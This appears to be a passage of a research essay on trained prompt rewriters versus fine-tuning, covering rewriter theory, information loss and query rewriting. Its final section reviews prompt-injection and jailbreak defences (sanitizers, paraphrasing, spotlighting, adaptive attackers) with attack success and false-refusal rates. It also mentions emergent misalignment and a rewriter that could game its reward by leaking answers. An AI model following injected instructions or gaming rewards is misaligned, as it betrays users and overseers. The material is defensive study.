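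| Comparison | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO against the original model | +7.0 | +8.7 |
| DPO against the original model | +20.4 | +18.1 |
| Rewriter against the original model | +18.5 | +13.1 |
| Rewriter against PPO | +13.8 | +7.9 |
| Rewriter against DPO | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| Rewriter and DPO together against the original model | +29.1 | +32.9 |

The rewriter clearly beat PPO but only tied with DPO, although the paper describes it as outperforming both. PPO did so much worse than DPO here that a better-tuned version might have matched the rewriter. The last row is more useful to a developer who can combine the rewriter with DPO, because together they beat the original model by much more than either did alone. Each must have improved something that the other did not.

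### The best possible rewriter

Trivedi and colleagues asked how close a rewriter can get to fine-tuning in principle. Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be the reward, a number that measures how good answer *y* is for the original request *x*. Because the reward depends on the original request, a rewriter gains nothing by replacing a hard question with an easy one. The rewriter *ρ* should maximise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *λ* KL(*ρ* ‖ *ρ*₀),

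where E is the average over requests, rewrites and answers, and *ρ*₀ is the rewriter before this training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained rewriter has moved from *ρ*₀. A large *λ* keeps it close to *ρ*₀, and a small *λ* lets it pursue reward more freely. The best rewriter under this objective is

*ρ**(*x′* | *x*) = *ρ*₀(*x′* | *x*) exp(*R*(*x*, *x′*)/*λ*) / *Z*(*x*).

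Here *R*(*x*, *x′*) is the average reward of the frozen model's answers to the rewrite *x′*, and *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose *ρ*₀ produces each of two rewrites half the time, and their average rewards are 0.8 and 0.5. The best rewriter produces the better one 95% of the time if *λ* is 0.1, and 57% of the time if *λ* is 1. For real text, *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible rewrite, which is infeasible to compute, so the researchers used PPO to approximate the solution.

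This objective would need to change to fit Bob's problem. He wants his agent to pay 60% of the time, but if the reward is 1 for paying and 0 for refusing, a rewriter with a small *λ* makes the agent pay as often as possible. Bob would have to reward the rewriter for matching that frequency across many answers instead of scoring each answer separately.

Theorem 6.1 in the paper limits how far the best rewriter can fall short. Let *J* be a system's average reward, *π* the frozen model, *π** the optimally fine-tuned model and *r*ₘₐₓ the highest possible reward. Let *d* be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of answers. Then

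*J*(*π**) − *J*(*ρ**) ≤ *r*ₘₐₓ E[*d*(*π**(· | *x*), *π*(· | *x*))] + *r*ₘₐₓ E[*d*(*π*(· | *x*), *π*(· | *x′*))] − *λ* E[KL(*ρ** ‖ *ρ*₀)],

where *x′* in the middle term is a rewrite by *ρ*₀.

| Part of the bound | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Distance between *π** and *π* | How much fine-tuning would change the answers. No rewriter can reduce this. |
| Distance between answers to *x* and to *x′* | How much the untrained rewriter already changes the frozen model's answers |
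| *λ* times the divergence, which is subtracted | A credit for how far training moves the rewriter |

If Bob's decider pays burning threats 10% of the time and a fine-tuned one would pay 60%, the distance between them is 0.5. With rewards between 0 and 1, this distance alone allows a shortfall of half the range. The bound is therefore loosest when fine-tuning would change the decider's behavior the most.

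The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the gap between a rewriter and fine-tuning. The real gap may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't show that a rewriter comes close to fine-tuning, and Trivedi and colleagues leave lower bounds to future work. They suggest that a rewriter can match fine-tuning once it has moved far enough from *ρ*₀ for the credit to cancel the two distances. But *λ* determines how far the best rewriter moves, and that may not be far enough.

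The bound can get worse as the rewriter improves. In the example with two rewrites, lowering *λ* from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the average reward from 0.786 to 0.800 but shrinks the credit from 0.050 to 0.007.

The experiments used two small rewriters and two frozen models. GPT-4 judged 100 pairs of answers for each combination of rewriter and model on each of three datasets. The table shows how often each frozen model with a rewriter won and lost against the same model alone.

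| Rewriter | Frozen model | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer | Orca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60–24 | 46–37 | 63–26 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 65–23 | 67–23 | 63–30 |
| Phi-3.5-Instruct | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 59–27 | 58–27 | 46–46 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 56–30 | 59–25 | 59–27 |

The rewriter won eleven of these twelve comparisons and tied one. All twelve were against the frozen model without a rewriter, so they don't test the theorem's comparison with fine-tuning. To compare the rewriter with fine-tuning, the paper plots average scores from a reward model and describes the rewriter as getting close to the fine-tuned model.

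One of the published examples also raises a doubt about the baseline. An answer about heart surgery was supposedly given to the user's original question, but it opens by offering a "refined version of the text" for another language model. It seems to be a reply to the rewriter's instruction, which was to rephrase a text for another language model. If other baseline answers had the same fault, the win rates are too high. The judge also marked this answer down because a length limit had cut it off before it reached the drawbacks of the surgery.

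### Rewarding the rewriter for results

Trivedi and colleagues did not test an untrained rewriter, so we can't tell from their results how much the training contributed. Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *TAPR*, training Phi-4-mini-instruct to rewrite the instruction for a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The frozen model got 56.3% of a set of factual questions right with the plain instruction "Answer the question", 48.8% with the untrained rewriter's version, and 59.2% with the trained rewriter's version. Most of the benefit of training therefore came from undoing the harm done by untrained rewriting. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so the remaining gain of about 3 points over the plain instruction is uncertain.

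Half of their reward came from the frozen model's answers. The other half came from judges who checked that the new prompt kept the original meaning and was well written. *Rewrite What Matters* (2026) omits that safeguard and rewards a rewriter of questions only for the accuracy of the frozen model's final answer. Such a rewriter could learn to solve the problem and put the solution in the question, which its instructions forbid but the reward does not penalise. Training a rewriter on Bob's outcomes alone would similarly reward it for writing "pay this one" into the threat if that improved those outcomes.

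Training with rewards requires many calls to the frozen model, which is expensive if the model is a leading commercial one. Developers may be able to train with a cheaper model and switch afterwards. In *RLPE* (2026), a model reads records of another model's attempts at a task, writes a prompt for it, and is rewarded according to how well the prompt works. The trained prompt writer also improved models from other families and models six times larger than the one it was trained with.

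### A preference or a clearer request?

A judge might prefer the answers to rewritten prompts for at least two reasons. The rewriter may have made the model favour something the user did not ask for, or it may have spelled out what the user wanted all along. The judges in these studies had instructions to consider depth and level of detail, which the rewriters often asked for. A user who wanted a two-line answer about Turing might well have preferred the answer to the original prompt.

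Testing prompts that are already clear is one way to separate the explanations, and Song, Gao and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *P-Aligner*. They wrote down principles for improving a prompt, such as adding background, improving the tone or asking for facts instead of opinions. GPT-4 applied one principle at a time to 10,000 prompts, while a search procedure tracked which sequences of edits led to the answers a reward model scored highest. Song and colleagues then used DPO to train a small rewriter to prefer the best version of each prompt to the worst.

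On the four test sets that Cheng and colleagues used, GPT-4-turbo's answers to the original prompts beat GPT-4o's answers 7% of the time on average. That rose to 22% with Cheng and colleagues' rewriter and to 58% with the new one. GPT-4-turbo was much closer to GPT-4o than a 7% win rate implies, so much of the judging probably depended on style.

Both rewriters helped less on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. Song and colleagues link this to its clearer, more specific prompts, which leave less to improve. The paper's headline gain for GPT-4-turbo is 28.35 points over the older rewriter, but the gains on the four other test sets average 35. The headline figure would fit an average over all five sets if the gain on ArenaHard were only about 1 point. The smaller gains on ArenaHard suggest that much of what these rewriters do is clarify prompts, though the difficulty of its prompts alone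 might also limit the gains.

Some edits do impose the developer's preference, making changes the user did not ask for. One of the principles adds an instruction to politely decline requests that involve offensive content, and Cheng and colleagues trained their rewriter to turn unsafe requests into harmless ones. But the win rates combine these cases with ordinary clarifications, so they don't measure how reliably the rewriter imposed the developer's preference.

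A better test uses a preference that nobody could infer from the request. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, asked GPT-4o mini to write reviews for five named users, each with a secret preferred length or reading level. A small trained model, the advisor, added advice to each request and learned the preferences only from the rewards that the finished reviews received. The reviews scored 0.94 out of 1 for length and matched the right reading level 99.6% of the time. The advisor did better than a prompt that listed every user's preference, apparently because GPT-4o mini then had to find the relevant entry and apply it.

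This shows that a trained model can give a frozen one a preference it didn't have. Code could measure the length without a judge's opinion. But GPT-4o mini still read the original request, which Bob's decider must not do, so this is not quite a test of a rewriting scaffold.

Asawa and colleagues also compared advice with retraining on translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material. The baseline model scored 31.17 on a measure of similarity to the correct translation. It scored 38.98 with a trained advisor and 42.38 after being retrained with reinforcement learning. The advisor produced about 70% of the improvement that retraining did, though it was less than half the size of the model it advised. Translation depends more on knowledge than on preference, so the gap between advice and retraining might be smaller for a choice the model can already make.

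### Risk aversion

A prompt can be enough when the developer only wants to shift an agent in a general direction. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025), naming a value in the prompt raised a score for expressing that value from 0.57 to 0.83. Setting the strength of a preference is much harder, as Wang, Li and Chen found for attitudes to risk in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025).

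Six small models completed a standard investor questionnaire on which higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.72 with a neutral prompt, 44.60 when told to be aggressive and 15.92 when told to be cautious. But a real investor is somewhere in between, and may want an agent that accepts some gambles and refuses others.

The researchers therefore described the target as a utility function *u*, which gives each amount of money a value. An agent with this function compares the average utility of a risky option *R* with that of a safe option *S*, and chooses the risky one with probability

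P(risky) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*[*U*(*R*) − *U*(*S*)])),

where *β* sets how strongly it responds to the difference. Showing the models up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not make them follow the target any better. Training on such choices did. For a moderately cautious target, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agreed with held-out choices 83.4% of the time after training on the correct answers and 92.2% after DPO. The target function itself would have scored 94.3%, because its choices are partly random.

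Wang and colleagues did not test a rewriter, but code could convert their lotteries exactly into guaranteed payments of equal value. One of their sample questions offers either a 50% chance each of $100 and $200 or a 60% chance of $120 and a 40% chance of $140. Under the moderately cautious target, where utility is the logarithm of the amount, these are worth the same as guaranteed payments of $141 and $128. A rewriter could show the decider only those two amounts. The decider would then almost certainly choose correctly, but the code would have left it little to decide, and the method would fail for risks without stated probabilities and prices.

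Fine-tuning did not fully solve that problem either. On a questionnaire covering several areas of life, training on lotteries changed the models' attitudes to financial risk much more than to health, ethical or social risks. This is useful to a developer who wants a cautious investor without side effects, but not to one who wants an agent that is cautious in general.

A fine-tuned preference is also harder to adjust for each user. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) tries to fix this by training one model that takes the desired level of risk aversion as an input. In that paper, "risk" refers to rare harmful outputs, not gambles.

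### Side effects of retraining

The effects of fine-tuning sometimes spread much further than they did with the lotteries. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming, including claims that AI should enslave humans. This did not happen when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the insecure code alone can't explain the change.

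Training on desirable traits can have side effects. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, used DPO to train eight open models on each of 15 values, such as empathy, honesty and privacy, and included deception and violence for comparison. Training on one value also changed how often the models expressed others, sometimes including contrasting ones. Positive values made the models safer, but every value made them more validating and sycophantic, and their language more human-like.

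The way the researchers chose their data may explain part of this. They took pairs of answers in which only one expressed the target value and always trained towards that answer, even if the original raters had rejected it, as they had in 53% of the empathy pairs. When people checked the selected answers, they found the intended value in 77% on average, but in only 38% for empathy. Some of the spread may therefore come from whatever else those answers had in common. In some tests, Arora and colleagues also combined training with a prompt naming the value, so those results can't isolate the effect of changing the weights.

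Developers can try to limit such effects by mixing in examples from situations where behaviour should stay the same, so that training penalises changes there. They can also train on the model's own answers, which should require smaller changes to the weights than imitating another model. Oesterheld and colleagues did both to some extent when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on threats, but their results don't show how well either method prevents side effects outside bargaining.

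A third option is to prompt the model for the target behaviour during training, which leaves less for the weights to learn. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) shows that the prompt's wording matters. The study trained models to admit factual errors and measured whether this made them more likely to admit hidden objectives. A training prompt that told the models to admit errors weakened this effect, as expected, but one that gave them a broadly honest character strengthened it.

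A trained rewriter can also change behaviour that the developer did not intend to change. The rewriter by Cheng and colleagues processes every prompt. It often leaves good prompts alone, but when a user asked for a summary, it tended to alter the passage to be summarised as well as the instruction. Asawa and colleagues had better results with their advisors. Those trained on review length and on the style of worked solutions left GPT-4o mini's accuracy on mathematics problems essentially unchanged. Such side effects are easier to avoid with an advisor, because the decider still sees the original request even when the advice is bad.

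## Tests of the rewriting step alone: refusals, lost details and query rewriting

A rewriter can spoil a decision by refusing to write the new text or by changing something it should have kept. Researchers have measured both failures without an attacker, mostly in studies of translation, summarising and search.

### Why rewriters refuse

Bob's rewriter has to write a threat, while his decider only has to read it and answer whether to pay. Companies train their models not to write threats, so the model may treat the rewriting job as a request to intimidate someone, even though the text never leaves Bob's own software. Similarly, a rewriter that removes names from a report of an assault still has to describe the assault, and one that simplifies a patient's message may have to restate how many tablets they swallowed. A decider that only sorts such messages by urgency doesn't have to write out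 these details.

*Translate, then Detect* (2025) used language models to translate abusive comments into English for an English-language classifier. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small general-purpose model, refused some of the translations. After further training on translation data, it refused less often in every language tested. People checked a sample of the apparent refusals and found that the retrained model had translated every comment in it. So a developer who can't retrain the decider may still be able to fix refusals by retraining a small rewriter. However, the extra training could make abuse detection less accurate in languages with little training data.

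In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, refusals to paraphrase exam questions were rare and typically due to explicit language or similar content. *CausalDetox* (2026) asked Vicuna-13B, an older open model, to write toxic versions of sentences from two collections. The model produced usable text for 99.57% of one collection but only 88.4% of the other. The paper attributes the difference to the second collection being more explicit and aggressive. Some of the unusable outputs were nonsense, so the refusal rate was lower than the share of unusable outputs.

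Medical content seems to cause few refusals when the model only has to answer a question. *HealMed* (2026) found that GPT-4o declined 0.44% of open-ended medical questions and GPT-5.4 declined 0.06%. GPT-4o's rate reached 2.00% in Zulu, so one group of users can be refused more often than the average. These tasks are all less awkward than Bob's, for which Oesterheld and colleagues got valid results from GPT-3.5 in only 55 of 101 scenarios.

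### What to do after a refusal

The table compares four fallbacks using the invented values from the theory section, where the rewriter refuses 45% of threats and the agent would give in to 56% if the rewriter never refused.

| Fallback | Share of burning threats the agent gives in to |
|---|---|
| Pass the original through | 35% |
| Stop, and count that as not paying | 31% |
| Try up to three times, if each attempt is independent | 52% |
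| Send refused threats to a second model that refuses one in ten of them | 54% |

Passing the original through is reasonable when the rewrite is only meant to make a request clearer, because at worst the request is no clearer than before. It is a poor choice for blinding, because the decider sees what the scaffold was supposed to hide. This would happen, for example, if a rewriter refused to redact an application because the applicant describes a racist attack.

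Stopping keeps the decision blinded, but someone still has to make it. If the scaffold asks Bob whether to pay, he will decide knowing that the fire won't hurt him, which undoes the blinding. It would be better to ask Bob only for the translation and leave the decision to the agent.

Retrying a refused rewrite doesn't require a person, but the rewrite the model eventually produces may be milder than the threat it replaces. A developer should therefore check rewrites that took several attempts separately from the rest. Using a second model avoids some of the repeated refusals, but it may word threats differently from the first. If it handles all the violent threats, its wording could affect how often the agent pays.

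For a narrow task like Bob's, code could also put the amount into a fixed sentence about advertisements. This would avoid refusals, but the code would handle only the kinds of threat that Bob had anticipated.

### Which details change first

Several experiments on rewriting resemble the children's game of telephone, in which each player whispers a message to the next. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. After each round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked how many facts still matched the original. Accuracy fell faster through Thai than through French, and faster with Mistral-7B than with Llama-3.1-8B.

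One text was about a lorry driver who was fined after his fallen load wrote off a £50,000 car. After two rounds of translation through Thai, the car was only damaged. After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000. The number was the same, but it now described the fine instead of the car, and the currency had changed. By round 50, the fine had become compensation.

A scaffold normally rewrites a message once, so the hundredth round of rewriting matters much less than the first. But errors could build up in a long negotiation if the code feeds each rewritten conversation back into the rewriter. The code can prevent this by keeping the original messages and always rewriting from those.

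Stronger models with stricter instructions can avoid most of this loss. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, passed work notes with twelve facts each through six rewrites. With DeepSeek-v4-flash, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every format tested. All of them survived when the model was told to convey every fact in ordinary prose and copy numbers, names and codes exactly. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model, between 61% and 82% survived. A developer who uses a tiny rewriter to save money may lose facts that the decider needs.

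Zeng's test used tidy artificial notes, and the instructions asked for a complete copy. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) told Gemini 3.0 Flash to share "the important parts" of a news article with the next agent. After 100 relays, an average of 8.8 of the 26 tracked details remained, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 relays. Names of people and places tended to survive, while hedges, quotations and supporting details such as a vote count soon disappeared. The instruction probably explains much of the difference from Zeng's result, because it encouraged the model to leave things out.

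Language models can drop hedges even when they have to preserve the meaning. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), Belem, Wu and colleagues had five models paraphrase single sentences from research findings and chest X-ray reports. One report gave a lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase presented it as the explanation. Another language model judged that the paraphrases had changed the expressed certainty in 37.5% to 64% of the research sentences and 24% to 38% of the X-ray sentences. Most of the five models raised the certainty more often than they lowered it.

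This could make Bob's agent pay too often. If "I might burn 100 dollars" becomes "I will spend 100 dollars on advertisements", the decider may give in to a threat it would otherwise have recognised as a bluff. Errors that mostly go in one direction don't cancel out over many threats the way random mistakes do.

Larger models did not reliably solve the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of the X-ray sentences 29.1% of the time, and the larger Claude Opus 4.7 did so 27.4% of the time. Instructions to preserve meaning, avoid inventing content and keep the same certainty reduced the average rate of certainty changes for research findings from 50.6% to 40.1%. They also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, which would help Bob's average but not the individual decisions.

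The exact rates are uncertain because people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. Belem and colleagues measured agreement between their human judges at about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model that did the judging matched the average human view better than a typical person did.

The right amount of randomness also depends on which error matters. Mohamed and colleagues found that facts survived better when the model almost always chose its most likely next word, but Belem and colleagues found that this setting made changes in certainty more common.

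Tone tends to drift towards a default. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, emotional texts became muted and analytical. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, found that repeated rewriting pulled toxicity towards a default level more strongly than length. A rewriter might therefore make a vicious threat sound like a business proposal, which could lead the decider to pay less often.

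There is less evidence about negations and conditions, although losing a "not" or an "unless" can reverse a message's meaning. Zeng's notes included prohibitions and deadlines, so the strong model's near-perfect scores are somewhat reassuring.

Different models are also likely to make different errors. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), which had models edit documents repeatedly, deletions made up 70% to 73% of the damage done by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% of the damage done by Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which mostly altered content instead. Alterations are harder to notice because the new text looks complete. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when told to make only grammar edits.

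### The cost of rewriting everything

Without a detector, the rewriter also changes messages that were already fine. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* gives some idea of the harm this can do. GPT-4o mini paraphrased each question from six multiple-choice tests five times, leaving the answer options unchanged, and 34 models answered the paraphrased questions. Accuracy fell significantly, though the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable.

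Part of that drop may not carry over to real use. The tests were published between 2017 and 2020, so the models may have seen the original wording in training and lost that advantage when rewriting changed it. Rewriting a private email would not cause this loss, because the models would not have seen the email in training.

Two tests of paraphrasing as a security measure also recorded its effect on ordinary work. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found no loss of quality on harmless prompts, with an average score of 0.287 without paraphrasing and 0.305 with it. In *PARSE* (2026), which used professional documents, paraphrasing lowered the score for useful work to 82.8%, about 9 percentage points below the baseline. Professional documents may depend more on exact wording, but the two studies measured quality differently, so it isn't clear how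 much the type of text explains the different results.

Rewriting also adds a delay that is hard to avoid, because the decider can't start until the rewriter has finished. A safety filter, by contrast, can run at the same time as the main model, because the system can discard the answer if the filter flags a problem.

### Rewriting search queries

Search systems have long used rewriting, and results from them help show when it works. Many modern systems convert a question and every document into lists of numbers, then return the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. If the question and the relevant document use different words, their numbers can be too far apart for the search to find the document. Rewriting the question before the search is meant to bring them closer.

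Query rewriting is particularly useful in conversation. If someone has been asking about a vaccine and then types "What about for children?", the search system needs a version that names the vaccine. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes other methods, such as spelling out abbreviations and adding synonyms. In a method called HyDE, a language model writes a hypothetical answer and the system searches for documents that resemble it. The answer may be wrong but can still contain wording similar to that of a relevant document.

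Kotte (2026), in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, found that the same rewriter improved search results on one topic and worsened them on another. Ministral 8B rewrote questions for two search models, MPNet and BGE. Kotte scored the first ten results from 0 to 1, with higher scores when relevant documents appeared near the top. Averaged over the search models with and without extra training, rewriting raised scores on COVID-19 questions by 5.1% and lowered them on finance questions by 9.0%. It made no real difference on questions about scientific claims. The COVID-19 gain comes from only 50 questions and is statistically borderline.

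Rewriting helped when it replaced an unusual term with the one most documents used. Changing "2019-nCOV" to "COVID-19" raised one question's score from 0.32 to 0.87. The finance questions already used the right terms, so changing them was more likely to do harm. When the rewriter changed "transfer stock into my Roth IRA" (a retirement account) to "rollover stock", the score fell from 1 to 0 because the relevant document used only "transfer".

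Some rewrites changed what the person was asking. A personal finance question about how "taking over payments" works became a question about e-commerce platforms. A general question about the 1099 tax form became one about a specific variant, the 1099-NEC. A person using a search engine may notice the mistake in the results and try again, but a decider given the same rewrite would answer the wrong question.

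Kotte also briefly retrained the search models on finance questions, which allows a direct comparison between rewriting and retraining. The table shows the change in score for each search model.

| | Finance, MPNet | Finance, BGE | COVID-19, MPNet | COVID-19, BGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the question | −10.3% | −8.7% | +8.9% | +1.7% |
| Retraining on finance questions | +1.4% | +4.3% | −0.9% | +7.5% |

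Retraining worked better on the subject it covered and did little harm on others, but it needed about 5,000 training questions, while rewriting needed none. With MPNet, rewriting did much better on COVID-19.

Rewriting only the questions that need it is difficult. Kotte tried to predict which rewrites would do harm, but even with information that a real system would not have, could not reliably beat a policy of never rewriting. A cautious prompt worked better than a permissive one. On finance questions, rewriting lowered the score in 23.6% of cases when the instructions were to preserve all technical terms, and in 42.4% when they were to expand and clarify freely.

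*Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) found that rewriting queries tended to help weaker search models and hurt stronger ones. If deciders behave similarly, a rewrite that only clarifies will become less useful as they improve. This doesn't apply to Bob's rewriter, because a better decider would still know that burning money is harmless.

Training can teach a rewriter when to leave a question unchanged. *WeFair* (2026) used human feedback to train small rewriters for a short-video search service. Its larger model had an overall accuracy of 73.48%, higher than Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek 4.1. Gemini changed the meaning of questions less often, largely because it failed to rewrite many that needed rewriting. A low rate of meaning changes is therefore weak evidence of a good rewriter unless the developer also counts missed rewrites.

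Search systems can keep the original question as a safeguard, which a rewriting scaffold often can't do. They can search with several versions and combine the results. *When More Reformulations Hurt* (2026) found that extra versions at first brought in more relevant documents, but later ones brought in so many irrelevant documents that results got worse. Its remedy is to rank all the retrieved documents against the original question. For Bob, any comparison with the original situation has to happen in a separate step from the decision.

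### Checking a rewrite

Suppose Bob's rewriter receives the first message below and produces one of the other two.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Pay me 300 dollars by Friday or I might burn 100 dollars of my own money. If you close on Saturdays, you need not pay. |
| Good rewrite | Pay me 300 dollars by Friday or I might spend 100 dollars on advertisements against you. If you close on Saturdays, you need not pay. |
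| Bad rewrite | Pay me 300 dollars by Friday or I will spend 100 dollars on advertisements against you. Even if you close on Saturdays, you need to pay. |

The bad rewrite makes the threat certain and removes Bob's way out. A similarity score is the easiest check to run but would not reliably catch either error. A simple version measures the share of the original's distinct words that appear in the rewrite, which is 77% for the good rewrite and 68% for the bad one. A message the rewriter failed to change would score 100%. In a longer message, two wrong words would barely affect the score. Scores that compare meaning handle synonyms better but also penalise the change from burning to advertising, which Bob wants.

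How well a list of protected facts works depends on which facts it contains. The bad rewrite would pass a code check that "300", "100", "Friday" and "Saturdays" all appear. Adding "might" and "not" to the list would catch both errors, but the check would then reject a harmless change from "might" to "may", and it would still miss a rewrite that swapped the 300 and the 100.

Zeng's results show both weaknesses of matching exact words. With the strong model, it undercounted the surviving facts by up to 8 percentage points because some had survived in a different form. With the weak model, it sometimes counted facts as kept when the words were still there but no longer connected in the right way. For the main measure, a model answered questions from the rewritten text, and its answers were compared with the known facts. For Bob, a question such as "Does he have to pay if he closes on Saturdays?"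 would expose the bad rewrite. This check misses any detail the questions don't cover, and on real messages a model would first have to extract the correct answers from the original.

Back-translation can test a rewrite without a list of details to check. A fresh model turns the advertising threat back into a burning threat, and code compares the result with the original. The intended change should cancel out, leaving "will" and the lost exception as the main differences. Mistakes usually survive the rewrite back, so the comparison can catch them. When Zeng put a wrong name into the weak model's notes, the name was still there after three rewrites in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format.

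Back-translation can miss errors in the part that is meant to change. If the rewriter had written "advertisements that will ruin your business", the back-translator might remove the claim about ruin along with the advertisements, and the comparison would show no error. Back-translation can also introduce its own errors, which could make a correct rewrite look wrong.

A person who reads both versions would probably notice the missing exception and an invented claim about ruin. They are less likely to notice a change from "might" to "will", given that the human judges agreed so little about certainty. People can also usually read only a sample of the rewrites. If one rewrite in 200 has a serious error, a random sample of 100 will contain no serious errors about 61% of the time. Bob would do better to read more of the threats that the rewriter first refused and the ones with conditions or hedges.

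## Tests with an attacker: input sanitizers and paraphrasing defences

A rewriter that garbles one ordinary message in 200 may fail much more often when an attacker searches for the messages it handles badly.

In these tests, the intended preference is for the agent to follow instructions from the developer and the user, and to treat text from anywhere else as information. If Bob asks for a summary of a supplier's email, and the email contains an instruction to send back his customer list, the agent should mention the instruction without carrying it out. Prompt injection is an attack that gets a model to act on such instructions. It is possible because the developer's instructions, the user's message and any retrieved document reach the model as one sequence of tokens, as Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) explain in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under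 Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*.

In indirect prompt injection, the user is honest and the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or tool output. In direct prompt injection, often called jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and wants content that the model would normally refuse to produce. In the direct case, the intended preference must therefore be to follow the developer's rules over the user's request.

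Rewriting is easier against indirect attacks, because the code can identify which text came from outside and the rewriter can try to remove every instruction from it. In a direct attack, the hostile text is also the request the model is supposed to answer.

### The sanitizer as a target

A sanitizer is a rewriter that removes or defuses hostile instructions before the decider reads the text. A sanitizer that is itself a language model has the same weakness as the decider, because it also receives its instructions and the hostile text as one sequence. If the hostile text gets it to copy a passage unchanged, the decider receives that passage as if it were clean.

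The developer can limit the damage by giving the sanitizer no tools, so an attacker who controls it can alter text but not send money. The attack also has to work twice, because the sanitizer's output must still mislead the decider.

Some evidence suggests that attacking the sanitizer itself raises the success rate of attacks only slightly. *SafeFlow* (2026) describes a defence that traces untrusted information through a group of agents, partly using a language model. Attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time when nothing in the text was aimed at that model, and 14.1% to 15.4% of the time when something was. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that an automated attacker's direct attempts to influence their rewriting step all failed. They credit the rewriter's short context and narrow instructions. Both teams tested their own defences, and a more determined attacker might do better.

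### Paraphrasing a harmful request

Bayoumi and colleagues tested defences against direct attacks on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which a classifier judged that the answer contained the harmful content.

In the paraphrasing defence, another small model reworded each request before the target model answered it. The attack success rate fell from 34.0% to 31.3% on Qwen and from 21.7% to 13.7% on Llama. The drop on Qwen is only eight requests, which could easily be chance.

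The weak result makes sense because researchers first proposed paraphrasing as a defence against a different attack, which used unreadable strings of characters. A computer search had found that these strings made refusals less likely, but they stop working when someone rewords them. A harmful request in plain language is still harmful after a faithful paraphrase, so the rewriter can do little to change the decider's answer.

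Another defence applied paraphrasing and spotlighting only to requests that a classifier flagged as risky. Spotlighting puts untrusted text between markers and tells the model to treat it as data. The classifier missed 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Overall, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on Qwen and 14.7% on Llama. Applying spotlighting alone to every request resulted in lower success rates, 20.3% on Qwen and 7.0% on Llama.

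The theory section's calculation for missed detections applies here, with a detector that misses 39% of its targets. Bayoumi and colleagues removed the gate and accepted that harmless requests would also go through the defence.

### Attackers who try again

All of these figures come from a static test, in which the attacker sends one prepared prompt per request. An adaptive attacker can change its input and try again after a failure. Bayoumi and colleagues simulated one with a language model that had up to ten attempts at each request, and ran it against the undefended models and three defences. They did not test paraphrasing alone this way, so its modest benefit on Llama may not last beyond the first attempt.

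The three defences were spotlighting, the self-reminder and a layered defence. The self-reminder is a note, placed after the user's message, about the model's safety obligations. The layered defence combines spotlighting and the self-reminder, then has the model reread its answer in a separate context and replace it with a refusal if it looks harmful.

| Defence | Qwen: static | Qwen: adaptive | Qwen: false refusals | Llama: static | Llama: adaptive | Llama: false refusals |
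|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% | 21.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% | 7.0% | 31.3% | 13.6% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% | 4.0% | 11.7% | 25.6% |

The false refusals are refusals of 250 safe requests whose wording deliberately resembles that of harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer.

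Most of the attacker's advantage on Qwen came from having more attempts. On a sample of 100 requests, the attacker broke the layered defence on 48 when it could read the model's replies and on 41 when it learned only that each attempt had failed. If every attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed on about 64% of requests. The actual figure was lower, at 45%, presumably because some requests are much harder to get answered than others.

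Static results can also lead a developer to choose the wrong defence. On Llama, the self-reminder and spotlighting looked equally good in static tests, but spotlighting was about twice as easy to defeat once the attacker could try again.

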